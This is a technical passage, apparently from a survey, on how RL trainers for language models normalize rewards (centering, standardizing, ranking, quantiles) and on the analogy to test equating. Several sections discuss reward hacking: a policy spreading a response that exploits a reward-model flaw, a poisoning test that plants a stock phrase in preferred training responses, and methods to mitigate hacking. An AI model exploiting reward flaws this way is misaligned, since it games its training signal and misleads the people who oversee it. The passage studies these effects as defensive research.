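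Treating prompts equally helps when the range of scores depends more on the reward model than on the responses. For example, a reward model's scores might span five points for poems but only half a point for programs, even if the programs differ just as much in quality. With centering, the policy would then learn mostly from poems.

Ranking rewards within each prompt wastes training effort when the responses are almost equally good. If a user asks for the capital of France and all eight responses say Paris, the reward model may still score one higher for its punctuation. Ranking and standardizing turn that small difference into an update as large as one for a prompt where some responses are dangerous and others are helpful. Choi and colleagues present this amplification as an alternative to filtering out prompts with little variation in reward. A trainer can also combine the two approaches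 by ranking the responses to each prompt, then giving less weight to prompts whose scores differ by less than the reward model's typical error.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, observed the harm from amplifying small differences. They wanted a reasoning model to give right answers with less text, so they reduced the reward for a right answer by up to a fraction α, depending on its length. If all the answers to a prompt are right, their rewards lie between 1 − α and 1. Assuming they are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is α/√12, and the shortest answer has a standardized advantage of

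$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}$$

The penalty weight α cancels, so a tiny length penalty has the same effect on these prompts as a large one. When Arora and Zanette standardized the advantages, responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell sharply. When they didn't divide by the standard deviation and set α to 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model used 30% fewer tokens on a set of math problems and lost only 1% in accuracy.

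Ranking would have the same problem in groups where every answer is right, and it would extend the problem to mixed groups. Suppose seven of eight answers are right, with rewards evenly spaced from 0.9 to 1, and the eighth is wrong and gets 0. These are the advantages:

| Answer | Standardized | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest right answer | 0.53 | 2 |
| Longest right answer | 0.22 | −1.43 |
| Wrong answer | −2.63 | −2 |

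Standardizing keeps the large reward gap between right and wrong answers, so it still reinforces every right answer. Ranking makes a small difference in length count as much as the difference between the longest right answer and a wrong one. Ranking therefore upsets the intended balance between an important reward component and a minor one, even in groups where standardizing would preserve it.

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) also found that dividing by the standard deviation can hurt when rewards are graded. In its experiment, a model learned to expand search queries and documents so that a search system could match them better. Standardizing within each prompt amplified sampling noise, and centering with a separate rescaling step worked best. The experiment didn't test ranks, but they would equalize the prompts as standardizing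 does.

### How far the policy moves on each prompt

With a KL penalty, the scale of the scores also affects how far the policy eventually moves from the reference policy on each prompt. Suppose the reference policy's raw scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The optimal policy's exponential weighting then raises the mean by s²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, so the KL divergence is

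$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

and the win rate over the reference policy is Φ(s/(β√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The uniform quantiles of Balashankar and colleagues instead give the same win rate and KL divergence on every prompt. The table compares raw scores and quantiles at β = 0.1, with KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

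| Standard deviation of raw scores | Win rate, raw scores | KL, raw scores | Win rate, quantiles | KL, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.005 | 90% | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 12.5 | 90% | 1.30 |

With raw scores, a fivefold increase in spread makes the KL divergence 25 times as large. At s = 0.5, the optimal policy's average score is five standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The reference policy would produce a response that good about once in 3.5 million samples, so the reward model's training data probably contained nothing like it. At s = 0.01, the policy barely changes. A β large enough to prevent the extreme shift at s = 0.5 would make the policy change even less at s = 0.01.

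Training on raw scores is efficient if a point of reward means the same thing on every prompt. For a given total KL divergence, it produces the highest possible average score, because the policy changes most on the prompts where there is most to gain. Training on quantiles lowers that average in order to treat prompts equally. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether differences in the spread of scores between prompts reflect real differences in quality.

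A trainer could achieve much of this equalization without ranks by dividing each prompt's scores by the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores on that prompt. Every prompt with normally distributed scores would then have a KL divergence of 1/(2β²), which is 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.30 nats at β = 0.62. Quantiles also equalize prompts whose score distributions have different shapes, such as those with a long tail of bad responses.

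The equality no longer holds when many scores tie. If ties count as half, the quantiles of right and wrong answers differ by 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148, on every prompt. This raises a success rate of 1% to 60%, with a KL divergence of 2.1, and a success rate of 50% to 99.3%, with a KL divergence of 0.65. Raw rewards of 1 and 0 give the same policy at β = 0.2, so here too ranking only changes the scale of the rewards.

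### Easy, medium and hard training sets

Niu and colleagues tested how the difficulty of the training data affects their ranking method, which breaks ties between right answers by length and then by a ranking model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three datasets: GSM8K (easy), SimpleRL (medium) and Open-RS (hard). The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Training data | GRPO | DAPO | Niu and colleagues' method | Gain over GRPO |
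|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 53.5 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 54.3 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 53.7 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 0.7 |

On the medium set, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell from about 60% to about 40% during GRPO training. On the easy set, the share started low because the model often got every answer right. On the hard set, it stayed nearly constant, as prompts the model had begun to solve replaced those it had mastered. The ranking method gets an update from every group, including those where the answers are all right or all wrong.

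The easy set gained the least, although it should have gained at least as much as the medium set if only recovering unused groups mattered. The model may have little left to learn from a group of eight right answers beyond style and length. The gains are also so small that variation between runs could change their order.

Results across group sizes better support the idea that unused groups matter. On the medium set, the ranking method led GRPO by 0.4 points with groups of four and 1.0 with groups of eight, but both methods scored 55.4 with groups of 16. Niu and colleagues attribute GRPO's improvement to having fewer groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

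Another experiment used a random order instead of the ranking model's, but still placed right answers above wrong ones. The average score across four benchmarks was 36.3 for GRPO, 37.5 with the random order and 38.0 with the ranking model. About 70% of the ranking model's gain over GRPO therefore didn't require any information about which right answer was better.

This is surprising, because a random order should add only noise to groups where every answer is right. A likely explanation is that the method doesn't let a right answer's advantage fall below −0.001 or a wrong answer's rise above 0.001. If the random-order run kept this limit, training on a group of eight right answers would make some of them more likely while barely making any less likely. It would then reinforce right answers in general, much as Nie and colleagues' rule does, even though their order is random.

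## Which reward-model errors ranking removes and which it leaves

A ranking rule uses only the order of a prompt's scores, so it removes any error that leaves the order right. These are scale errors. An order error puts a worse response above a better one, and ranking passes it on to the policy. Suppose four responses to a prompt have true values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A reward model could get their scores wrong in five ways:

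| Error | Scores of the four responses | Simplest rule that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 53, 52, 51, 50 | Centering |
| Scale | 30, 20, 10, 0 | Standardizing |
| Order-preserving distortion | 20, 7.4, 2.7, 1 | Ranking |
| Random noise | 2.6, 2.9, 0.4, 0.7 | None, but it partly averages out |
| Systematic order error | 3, 2, 1, 4 | None |

GRPO already removes offset and scale errors by standardizing rewards, so switching to ranks removes only one more error, distorted gaps between scores. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how common that distortion is and on how ranking handles scores in the wrong order.

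### How the relation between score and rank varies

Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained on comparisons of helpful answers to score 100 responses to each of ten randomly chosen prompts, then plotted each response's score against its rank. On most prompts the scores, which run from 0 to 1, did not match the ranks, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt. A single correction for all prompts usually left large errors, while corrections based on each prompt's own quantiles left small ones.

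Their simplest correction raises every score for a prompt to a power, chosen so that the median response from the reference policy gets 0.5:

$$\hat q(x,y) = r(x,y)^{\,\log 0.5\,/\,\log r_{\mathrm{median}}(x)}$$

If the median score for a prompt is 0.8, the exponent is 3.1 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.72. If the median is 0.3, the exponent is 0.58 and the same score becomes 0.94. When Balashankar and colleagues matched the quantiles at two points instead of only at the median, the trained policy won more often for the same KL divergence. Matching ten points added little more, so two numbers per prompt captured most of the benefit. Standardizing also uses two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation, so it may remove much of the mismatch without ranks.

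The plot also doesn't show that the scores are wrong. If the reference policy writes mostly good answers to one prompt and mostly bad ones to another, the relation between score and rank will differ even when every score is right. To find distortion, a researcher would have to compare the gaps between scores with human judgments of how much better one response is than another.

Niu and colleagues recommend pure ranks for tasks without reliable right answers, because reward-model scores vary widely and their range is unstable. A range that shifts or stretches from prompt to prompt is an offset or scale error, which standardizing the scores within each prompt also removes. The unstable range is therefore a reason to prefer ranks to raw scores, but not to standardized ones.

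### One response with an exaggerated score

The advantage of ranks is clearest when one score is far too high. Suppose that seven ordinary responses in a group of eight score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, and that the eighth scores 50 because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. These are some of the advantages, with ranks from 2 to −2 as in the rule of Choi and colleagues:

| Response | Score | Standardized | Ranked |
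|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 50 | 2.47 | 2 |
| Best ordinary response | 0.6 | −0.34 | 1.43 |
| Middle ordinary response | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.29 |
| Worst ordinary response | 0 | −0.37 | −2 |

(The standard deviation here divides by G − 1, as Choi and colleagues' does. Dividing by G would raise the exploit's standardized advantage to 2.65.)

Standardizing already removes most of the effect of the score's size on the exploit's own advantage. If the exploit scored 5 instead of 50, its standardized advantage would be 2.46. But among the other seven responses, the standardized advantages of the best and worst differ by only 0.03, compared with 2.78 if the exploit were not in the group. The policy therefore learns almost nothing from the group about which ordinary answers are better. With ranks, the advantages of the best and worst ordinary responses differ by 3.43.

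Ranking also gives more responses an advantage with the correct sign than standardizing does. Suppose the exploit is a poor answer that should have scored −1. The group's mean would then be 0.14, so the five ordinary responses that score 0.2 or more should have positive advantages. Standardizing gives all five a negative advantage and the exploit a positive one, so six of the eight signs are wrong. Ranking gets three signs wrong, those of the exploit and the responses that score 0.2 and 0.3.

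The exploit still ranks first, so training makes it more likely under either rule. If 1% of the policy's responses use the exploit and the ordinary scores are nearly equal, an update with groups of eight raises the exploit's probability with a weight of 2.61 under standardizing and 2 under ranking. Ranking therefore slows the exploit's spread by about a quarter, but with enough training the policy still ends up using it every time.

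*STAR-GRPO* (2026) distinguishes the same two effects of a suspicious reward, which changes the update to its own response and shifts the baseline for the rest of the group. It scores each response in two ways and treats a discrepancy as a sign that the reward is unreliable. Unreliable responses count for less in the group's statistics. A second factor then reduces the final advantages, because equal weights would leave the statistics unchanged if all eight responses were equally doubtful. Ranks protect the other responses in a similar way, but the order of the scores doesn't show which score is suspicious, so reducing the exploit's own advantage requires other evidence.

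### Random noise in close comparisons

Now suppose that two responses differ by 0.1 in true value, and that the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of √2, so the better response scores higher with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.528$$

Ranking gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of 2 and the other −2, regardless of which is better. In the 47% of groups where the worse response scores higher, the update therefore pushes the model toward that response at full strength.

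Most of these pushes cancel over many groups, so the better response's advantage averages only 0.11. If the true gap were 3, the order would be right 98% of the time and the average would be 1.93. Ranking gives uncertain comparisons a small average effect, but each one adds as much noise to the updates as a comparison with a clear winner. Standardizing has the same problem here, because its advantages in a group of two are always 1 and −1.

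Centering gives the higher-scoring response half the observed difference and the other response minus half. The truly better response receives 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the signal is 7.1% of the noise. Ranking lowers this to 5.6%, and a trainer would need about 1.6 times as many pairs to learn the order equally well. In large groups, ranking compares each response with many others, and the trainer would need only about 5% more groups than with centering.

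These figures assume normally distributed noise. If one score in twenty has noise ten times as large, the occasional extreme values hurt centering, and ranking needs only about a third as many pairs. So whether ranking handles noise better depends on how often the reward model makes very large mistakes.

Reward-model errors average out only if they are unrelated to anything the policy can learn. A policy rarely writes the same long answer twice, so errors that vary unpredictably between answers average out, even though rescoring one answer usually gives the same score. If the reward model tends to overrate a confident tone, those errors don't average out, and training makes the policy sound more confident.

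### Noisy grades from a judge

A language model acting as a judge can give the same response different grades on different occasions. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured how much this changes the order of the responses. They took 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each. A 30-billion-parameter judge then graded every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

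They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the judge puts the responses in the same order every time and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds of grading. Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs a value of at least 0.9. The standard deviation of a single response's grades reached about 4.5, so one response could get a 2 in one round and a 10 in another.

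Even a good judge can show low agreement when eight responses are about equally good, because there is no correct order to find. Ranking and standardizing would still amplify the arbitrary differences between their rewards.

Patel and colleagues' remedy splits each grade into a series of pass marks. For every grade *k* from 1 to 10, a response passes if its grade is at least *k*. The method standardizes the passes and failures at each level separately and adds up the results:

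$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{r_i \ge k\} - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}}$$

Here μ_k is the share of the group that passes level *k*. Levels that all the responses pass or all fail contribute nothing.

Suppose seven responses in a group get grades of 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, and the judge mistakenly gives the eighth a 1 instead of a 6. Under ordinary standardizing, the mistake cuts the lead of the 7s over the 5s from 2.83 to 1.11. With pass marks, the lead falls only from 4.62 to 4.38, because the mistake mainly affects levels 2 to 5, which the other seven responses all pass.

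The mistaken response itself fares much worse, however. It is the only one to fail those four levels, and each failure costs it 2.65. Patel and colleagues therefore also tested weights that favor higher levels and levels that about half the group passes. One version also reduces the weight of levels below the group's median grade. The table compares the rules on the group with the mistake:

| Rule | Advantage of a 7 | Advantage of a 5 | Advantage of the mistaken 1 | Lead of 7 over 5, divided by the size of the mistaken advantage |
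|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardizing | 0.90 | −0.21 | −2.43 | 0.46 |
| Pass marks, equal weights | 4.02 | −0.36 | −12.45 | 0.35 |
| Pass marks, reduced weight below the median | 6.58 | −3.86 | −9.62 | 1.09 |
| Ranks from 2 to −2, with midranks | 1.71 | −1.14 | −2 | 1.43 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because Patel and colleagues rescale the advantages across the whole batch before the update. By this measure, pass marks with equal weights limit the mistake less well than standardizing does, and ranks limit it best. A response that leads by two grades passes two more levels, so pass marks are not a form of rank normalization. They rely on the bounded grading scale to limit extreme scores. In the version for continuous scores, a reward of 50 among ordinary scores below 1 would still have a huge advantage.

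In training, the pass marks helped slightly. Patel and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, with eight responses per prompt and one grade per response. Averaged over tests of factual grounding, conversation and instruction following, GRPO scored 46.9, pass marks with equal weights scored 47.8, and pass marks with reduced weight below the median scored 48.1. The reduced-weight version combined with MaxRL's division by the mean scored 46.0, compared with 44.5 for MaxRL alone.

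Patel and colleagues attribute the gains to better handling of noise, but another of their experiments casts some doubt on this. They graded each response 16 times and used the most common grade, which should remove much of the noise. The model trained with MaxRL then beat the original model in 54.6% of conversation comparisons, up from 53.2% with one grade. Using pass marks with a single grade raised this to 57.2%. If random noise were the main problem, the 16 grades should have brought MaxRL closer to that figure. The weighting probably helps in some other way too, for example by directing training toward grades that the policy has only begun to reach. The experiments did not include ranks.

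### How often the order is wrong

Repeated scoring cannot correct a reward model that consistently puts the wrong response first. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens on pairs in which one response has a deliberate flaw. The 13 types of flaw include unsupported appeals to authority, missing steps in an argument and answers to a slightly different question.

For the pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to include one flaw while keeping about the same length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were only 1% longer on average, so length explains little of the outcome. The general-purpose pairs came from an existing benchmark.

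Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored 967 test pairs. The weakest model scored the good response higher in 67.5% of pairs, and the strongest did so in 84.1%. Size predicted accuracy poorly, since a 3-billion-parameter model got 82.8% of the pairs right and a 20-billion-parameter model got 79.9%.

The averages hide much worse results on particular flaws. When the flawed answer left out caveats that the good one included, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21.4% of pairs, and another did so in 40%. Random noise alone would bring these shares down toward 50% but not below it. At 21.4%, ranking in groups of two gives the good response an average advantage of

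$$2\,(2 \times 0.214 - 1) = -1.14$$

and more samples only make the policy learn the wrong lesson more reliably.

The researchers designed these pairs to be difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often a reward model misorders ordinary responses. Most groups would contain fewer pairs that match a sound answer against a polished but flawed one. But if the policy writes even a few flawed answers that score well, training makes them more common, so the share of difficult comparisons can grow during a run.

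Liu and colleagues correct some of these errors by changing the reward model. In these models, the last step multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. They take pairs in which the flawed response scored higher, find the average difference between the two responses' features, and remove the part of the weights that rewards this difference. Unlike any rescaling of the scores, this edit can change which response ranks first. For the flaws they targeted, the share of pairs in the right order rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The edit had side effects in some models. In the 20-billion-parameter model, for example, accuracy on the other flaws fell from 82.8% to 80.9%.

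### What the poisoned-data test shows

Balashankar and colleagues report that calibrated reward models are less vulnerable to reward hacking, which seems to conflict with the limits of ranking. They added a stock phrase to the start of the preferred responses in the training data, so that a reward model could learn to reward the phrase instead of the content. They then tested the models on pairs in which the phrase appeared in the worse response. The calibrated models were much more accurate than the ordinary ones.

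Converting scores to quantiles preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, so it cannot have produced this result. An estimate from 100 reference responses can give two nearby scores the same quantile, but it cannot reverse them. The correction based on the median score also preserves the order. If a reward model ranks a pair of responses wrongly, none of these conversions will correct the ranking.

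The explanation is that this test used a different kind of calibration from the rest of the paper. Balashankar and colleagues note that it relied on a pointwise loss, which fits a score to each response separately, while the ordinary reward model learned from pairs. The two models therefore had different parameters and could rank responses differently. The result suggests that the pointwise loss made the reward model less dependent on the phrase. It is not evidence that ranking an existing model's scores would reduce reward hacking.

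Ranking limits how much a phrase like this can raise a response's reward. Suppose the reference policy's scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the phrase adds 2 to a response's score. A response that would otherwise be at the median moves from a reference quantile of 0.50 to 0.98. Adding 20 would move it only to 1. But at β = 0.1, even adding 2 makes the optimal policy's odds of choosing the response with the phrase over the same response without it about 120 times the reference policy's odds.

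### Errors in the sign of the advantage

Two papers from 2026 ask which reward errors actually harm training. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the assumption that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, since these make training encourage a response that it should discourage. They measure how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's centered advantage. If only the weights in the last step can change, the answer is

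$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where h_j is the list of the response's internal features and h̄ is the group's average. A response close to the group's mean score but with unusual features has a small Δ, so a slight change to the reward model could reverse its sign.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets how cautious the training is. For example, two responses whose features are both at a distance of 2 from the average, with advantages of 2 and 0.1, have Δ values of 1 and 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the first keeps 96% of its advantage and the second keeps 20%. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction.

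Ono and colleagues tested this on summarization and instruction following with two families of language models, using a separate reward model in place of human judgment. In most settings, the method had a higher win rate than plain centering or any of the three other defenses against reward hacking. This supports the idea that uncertain signs matter, but the method also makes the updates smaller overall, which by itself slows reward hacking.

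This method uses the gaps between scores, which ranking discards. Ranking still gives responses near the middle of a group small advantages, which limits the harm if their signs are wrong. The risk is greater when all the scores in a group are nearly equal, because a tiny change in the reward model could then swap the best response, with an advantage of 2, and the worst, with an advantage of −2. A trainer could calculate Δ from the raw scores and use it to shrink the ranked advantages, but Ono and colleagues did not test this combination.

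### Errors that do little harm, or even help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises during training. The paper proves its results for a simplified policy trained on a single prompt, using exact gradients rather than gradients estimated from samples.

Some errors are nearly harmless. If a bad response scores below the policy's average at the start of training, its exact score matters little, because training generally makes the response less likely. Similarly, if a reward model ranks the two worst responses in a group of eight in the wrong order, they swap ranked advantages of −1.43 and −2, but both advantages stay negative.

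Errors on very rare responses also have little effect at first. Shang and colleagues prove that if the true and mistaken rewards differ only on responses whose initial probability is below a threshold, training on either produces nearly the same policy. That threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the theorem does not rule out a rare exploit taking over in a long run. The threshold also shrinks as the error grows, but reference quantiles limit this effect because no error in a quantile can exceed 1.

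The surprising case is an error that speeds up learning. Suppose a policy produces the best response to a prompt 5% of the time, a mediocre one 35% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. If each response has its own parameter, that parameter grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. With the true rewards, the average is 0.225, and the rates are

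$$\text{best: } 0.05 \times 0.775 = 0.039, \qquad \text{mediocre: } 0.35 \times 0.275 = 0.096$$

The mediocre response's lead over the best one grows only because the policy produces it more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response a 0, the error helps the policy avoid getting stuck, because the mediocre response's rate becomes negative while the best response's rises to 0.048.

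Ranking can worsen or ease the trap. It worsens it in Yu's example with six responses, where the mediocre response's rate is 4.1 times the best one's with expected group ranks, compared with 2.5 times under the true rewards. Ranking would ease the trap if the mediocre response were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, because its rate under the true rewards would then be 5.9 times the best one's. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre response 0 would help under ranking too, because it would make that response's expected advantage negative.

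The same reasoning affects how developers should measure reward models. Accuracy on pairs counts every misordered pair equally, so Shang and colleagues designed versions of it that give more weight to the errors their theory identifies as harmful. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak. A reward model that gets 84% of pairs right could therefore train a worse policy than one that gets 80% right, depending on which pairs it gets wrong and which responses the policy already tends to write.

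## What test scoring teaches about comparing ranks across prompts

Even if a reward model ranked the responses to each prompt correctly, the ranks would not show how a response to one prompt compares with a response to another. Under the evenly spaced rule, the second-best of eight poems and the second-best of eight programs both get an advantage of 1.43, even if the poem is excellent and the program is useless. Testing organizations face a similar problem when two students take different versions of an exam.

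### Equating two forms of a test

Many testing programs write new questions for each test date so that students cannot pass on the answers. Testers call each set a form. Developers build the forms to the same specifications, but some still turn out harder than others. In *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, Kolen and Brennan (2014) define equating as a statistical process that adjusts for these differences so that scores on the forms become interchangeable.

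A common method matches percentile ranks. For a whole-number score *y*, the definition that Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives for the percentile rank reduces to

$$P(y) = 100\left[\Pr(\text{lower score}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{score } y)\right]$$

This counts ties as half, as the win rate does. If F gives the percentile ranks on form X and G gives those on form Y, equipercentile equating converts a score *x* on form X to

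$$e_Y(x) = G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

which is the form Y score with the same percentile rank. Suppose two large groups of equal ability take two forms with four questions each:

| Score | Share on form X | Percentile rank on X | Share on form Y | Percentile rank on Y | Form Y equivalent of the X score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 25 | 15% | 12.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 30% | 55 | 20% | 30 | 3 |
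| 3 | 20% | 80 | 30% | 55 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 10% | 95 | 30% | 85 | 4.33 |

A score of 2 on form X and a score of 3 on form Y both have a percentile rank of 55, so they count as equal. Other scores convert to fractional values because the method spreads each score evenly over an interval one point wide. A score of 4 covers the range from 3.5 to 4.5, so a perfect score on the harder form can convert to 4.33.

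*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes two simpler methods. Mean equating adds the difference between the forms' averages, here 0.75, to every form X score. Linear equating also matches the standard deviations. Mean, linear and equipercentile equating adjust the same features of a distribution as centering, standardizing and ranking, respectively. Kolen notes that linear and equipercentile equating agree when the two distributions have the same shape, and that equipercentile equating needs larger samples.

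Kolen's illustration uses more than 3,000 people who took two forms of a mathematics test. In a group of eight responses, each is compared with only seven others, so the estimated percentile of a response at the policy's true median has a standard error of 19 points.

### Separating difficulty from ability

Suppose one group averages 72 out of 100 on form 1 of a test and another group averages 77 on form 2. Form 2 may be easier, or the group that took it may be more able. Testers have two main ways to find out.

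In the equivalent-groups design, test administrators hand out the forms alternately, so that neighbors get different ones. The two groups then differ only by chance, so the gap of 5 points measures the difference in difficulty.

When only one form is available per test date, testers put some of the same questions on both forms. In Kolen's example, the group that took form 1 answered 65% of these common questions correctly, and the group that took form 2 answered 75%. The form 2 group seems 10 points better but scored only 5 points higher, which suggests that form 2 is 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is too simple. In a later example with the same data, under a regression method, the form 2 group is only 4 points ahead, which makes form 1 harder by 1 point. Neither group took the other form, so the answer depends on assumptions about how each would have done on it.

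The common questions also have to be a small-scale copy of the whole test. Kolen describes two groups that are equally good overall. One scores 70% on one type of question and 80% on another, and the other group's scores are reversed. If three quarters of the common questions are of the first type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on them, and a tester would wrongly conclude that they differ in ability.

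A testing program could avoid all this by rescaling the scores on each date to an average of 50. But Kolen explains that if the students who take the test in August are stronger than those in February, a student would get a higher score by taking it in February. The average would also stay at 50 every year, even if students were learning more. Rank normalization and centering both have these two properties.

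### Prompts as test forms

The parts of the two problems correspond as follows:

| Testing | Training |
|---|---|
| Test form | Prompt |
| Test taker | Sampled response |
| Everyone who took the form | The policy's responses to the prompt |
| Number of correct answers | Reward-model score |
| Percentile rank | Group rank |

A response's score can be split into three parts:

$$r_i = d(x) + m(x) + e_i$$

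Here d(x) is how much the reward model overscores or underscores all responses to prompt *x*, m(x) is the average quality of the policy's responses to that prompt, and e_i is how far response *i* is from that average. Subtracting the group's mean removes both d(x) and m(x), apart from sampling error. Removing d(x) is useful because it is an error of the reward model, but m(x) is the policy's competence on the prompt, and no calculation on a single group's scores can separate the two. Ranking removes both terms too, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order, and it also removes the spread and shape of the scores.

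Equal ranks therefore mean equal quality only if the policy's responses to both prompts have the same distribution of quality. In the equivalent-groups design, random assignment gives each test form a group with the same distribution of ability, because a person's ability doesn't depend on which form they get. Sampling from one policy doesn't guarantee the same distribution of quality on both prompts, because a policy can be good at writing poems and bad at writing programs.

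Moses lists six requirements for a valid equating, which Holland and Dorans compiled in 2006 from earlier work. A pair of prompts reliably meets only two of them:

| Requirement | Meaning for two test forms | Two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal construct | Both forms measure the same ability | Fails for a poem and a program |
| Equal conditions | The instructions, timing and scoring procedure are the same | Holds if the sampling settings and reward model are the same |
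| Equal and high reliability | Both forms measure equally precisely, with little error | Uncertain, because reward-model noise can vary by prompt |
| Equity | At any level of ability, it makes no difference which form a person takes | Has no clear meaning without a shared measure of ability |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group the tester uses to estimate it | Fails when training changes the policy unevenly |
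| Symmetry | Converting from Y to X reverses the conversion from X to Y | Holds for percentile ranks |

Moses describes these requirements as aspirations that real tests seldom meet perfectly. Population invariance is the most relevant here. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) point out that when two tests are not equatable, the function that links their scores may differ between groups of people. In training, the policy is the population, and every update changes it. Suppose experts grade quality from 0 to 10, and the policy's poems and programs both start spread evenly between 2 and 6. Matching percentiles then links a poem of quality 4 to a program of quality 4. If training raises the programs to between 6 and 10 and leaves the poems unchanged, the same poem is linked to a program of quality 8.

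When tests measure different things, testers have the weaker goal of putting the scores on comparable scales. Moses gives the example of the SAT, an American college admissions test. In 1995 its publishers rescaled the mathematics and verbal sections so that both had a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 110 among students who graduated in 1990. A student who scores 610 in both sections has the same standing in each relative to those students, but this doesn't mean the student knows both subjects equally well. Ranks on two prompts are at best comparable in this sense, and group ranks are less comparable because they have no fixed reference group.

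Whether this matters depends on how the trainer uses the ranks. One of Kolen's exercises asks about a scholarship for the top 1% of students on each test date. Equating cannot change who wins, because it does not change the order of students who took the same form. If the scholarship instead goes to the top 1% of the whole year, equating can change the winners. An ordinary training step is like the scholarship for each date, since it compares only responses to the same prompt. Pooling responses from many prompts and keeping the highest-ranked ones is like awarding the yearly scholarship without equating. This can do harm, as in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection experiment, where removing each prompt's average made the chosen responses worse.

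### Scoring against others or against a standard

*Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) distinguishes two ways to interpret a test result. A norm-referenced test compares a person's performance with other test-takers' performance, while a criterion-referenced test compares it with a standard set beforehand. A driving test is criterion-referenced because a learner passes by driving safely, regardless of how well other learners drive.

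The psychologist Robert Glaser made the distinction influential in a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*. According to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War with methods that mainly compared them with one another, and later questioned whether such methods suit instruction that succeeds. If a course works, nearly everyone masters the material, and the remaining differences are little help in judging who can do the job. Frederiksen and White add that early norm-referenced tests served mainly to select students or assess a program's results, and did not give teachers precise information about what a particular student already knew.

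Norm-referenced scores are still useful. A college with 100 places needs to rank its applicants, because a pass mark would admit too many or too few. Standards are also hard to set. Moses describes how panels of judges decide what a competent person should be able to do, then look for the score that matches, a process that rests mainly on judgment. Deciding what score makes a poem good enough is even harder, though two readers may readily agree on which of two poems is better.

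The choice of comparison group also matters. *Popham on the Types of Test* describes the norm group as people who took the same test earlier. Because that group stays fixed, a later class can score above the group's average. Comparing scores with a fixed group corresponds to using a reference quantile. Group ranks are closer to grading on a curve, where each class is its own norm group and some students must come last however much everyone has learned.

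Suppose an expert grades responses from 0 to 10 and considers anything below 6 unacceptable. On one prompt, the policy's four responses deserve 4, 3, 2 and 1. On another, they deserve 10, 9, 8 and 7:

| Response | Grades, bad group | Grades, good group | Ranked advantage | Centered advantage | Grade minus 6, bad group | Grade minus 6, good group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | −2 | 4 |
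| Second | 3 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.5 | −3 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 8 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −4 | 2 |
| Worst | 1 | 7 | −2 | −1.5 | −5 | 1 |

Ranking makes an unacceptable response more likely in the bad group and a good response less likely in the good group. Centering and GRPO do the same, so switching to ranks doesn't introduce this behavior.

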